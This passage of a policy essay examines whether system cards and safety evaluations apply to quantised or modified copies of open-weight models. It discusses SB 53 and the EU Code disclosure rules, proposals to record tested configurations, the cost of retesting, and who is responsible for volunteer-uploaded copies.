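To tell whether a system card applies to the model they are using, customers would need to know which snapshot (a saved copy of the weights) the company tested, at what precision and with which settings. They would also need the same details for the version they receive. SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose either set of details. Under the European Code, a Model Report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

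### Naming the version, or testing all of them

Ferrara proposes that every evaluation record the precision and configuration of the version tested, and that rules require evaluations to name the configuration users get. This would take very little effort and would let buyers and regulators see when the tested version differs from the deployed one, though it would not by itself make any model safer.

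Precision alone would not be enough to identify a version. In the cases Ferrara examined, the usual labels understated compression by a factor of 3 to 14, while llama.cpp's Q2_K label overstates it. A better record would name the inference engine, chat template and sampling settings, and include a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that almost certainly changes if the file does. The European Commission's Code already comes close to this for the largest models, because it requires reproducible evaluations and gives disclosure of "environmental parameters" as an example of good practice.

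Ferrara also wants developers to re-evaluate quantised versions with open-ended questions in several languages, because such questions revealed stereotypes that short tests missed. This would be much more expensive, and there are reasonable objections to doing it for every version.

The most obvious problem with testing every modified version is time. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 working days for most full evaluations of a systemic risk. A developer that tested ten formats one after another would need at least 200 working days, and might have replaced the model by then. The Code does not require developers to repeat assessments that are still appropriate. Earlier results are usually still appropriate for an 8-bit copy, because researchers have found only small shifts at that precision.

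The number of copies is a bigger problem, because volunteers upload new ones without asking the developer. Requiring the developer to test each copy would make publishing weights very risky. Many volunteers would probably stop if they had to do the testing themselves, and people with ordinary computers would lose access to useful models.

These objections apply strongly to a full evaluation of every copy, but much less to a short comparison of refusals. Kadadekar's tests of small models took about an hour of GPU time per version, including judging. Larger models would take longer, but a company that can afford to train one can afford to run the tests. Developers of safety-critical software accept far more tedious work when they check compiled code by hand. Evaluators also wouldn't have to test every upload, because they could start with the files that people download most.

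It is hard to find anyone with a duty to run the test on those files. A volunteer who uploads a 4-bit copy of a large open-weight model has no duties under SB 53 and is very unlikely to reach the European threshold. The original developer may be responsible in Europe, if Orrick's reading is correct, but it didn't make the file and may not know it exists.
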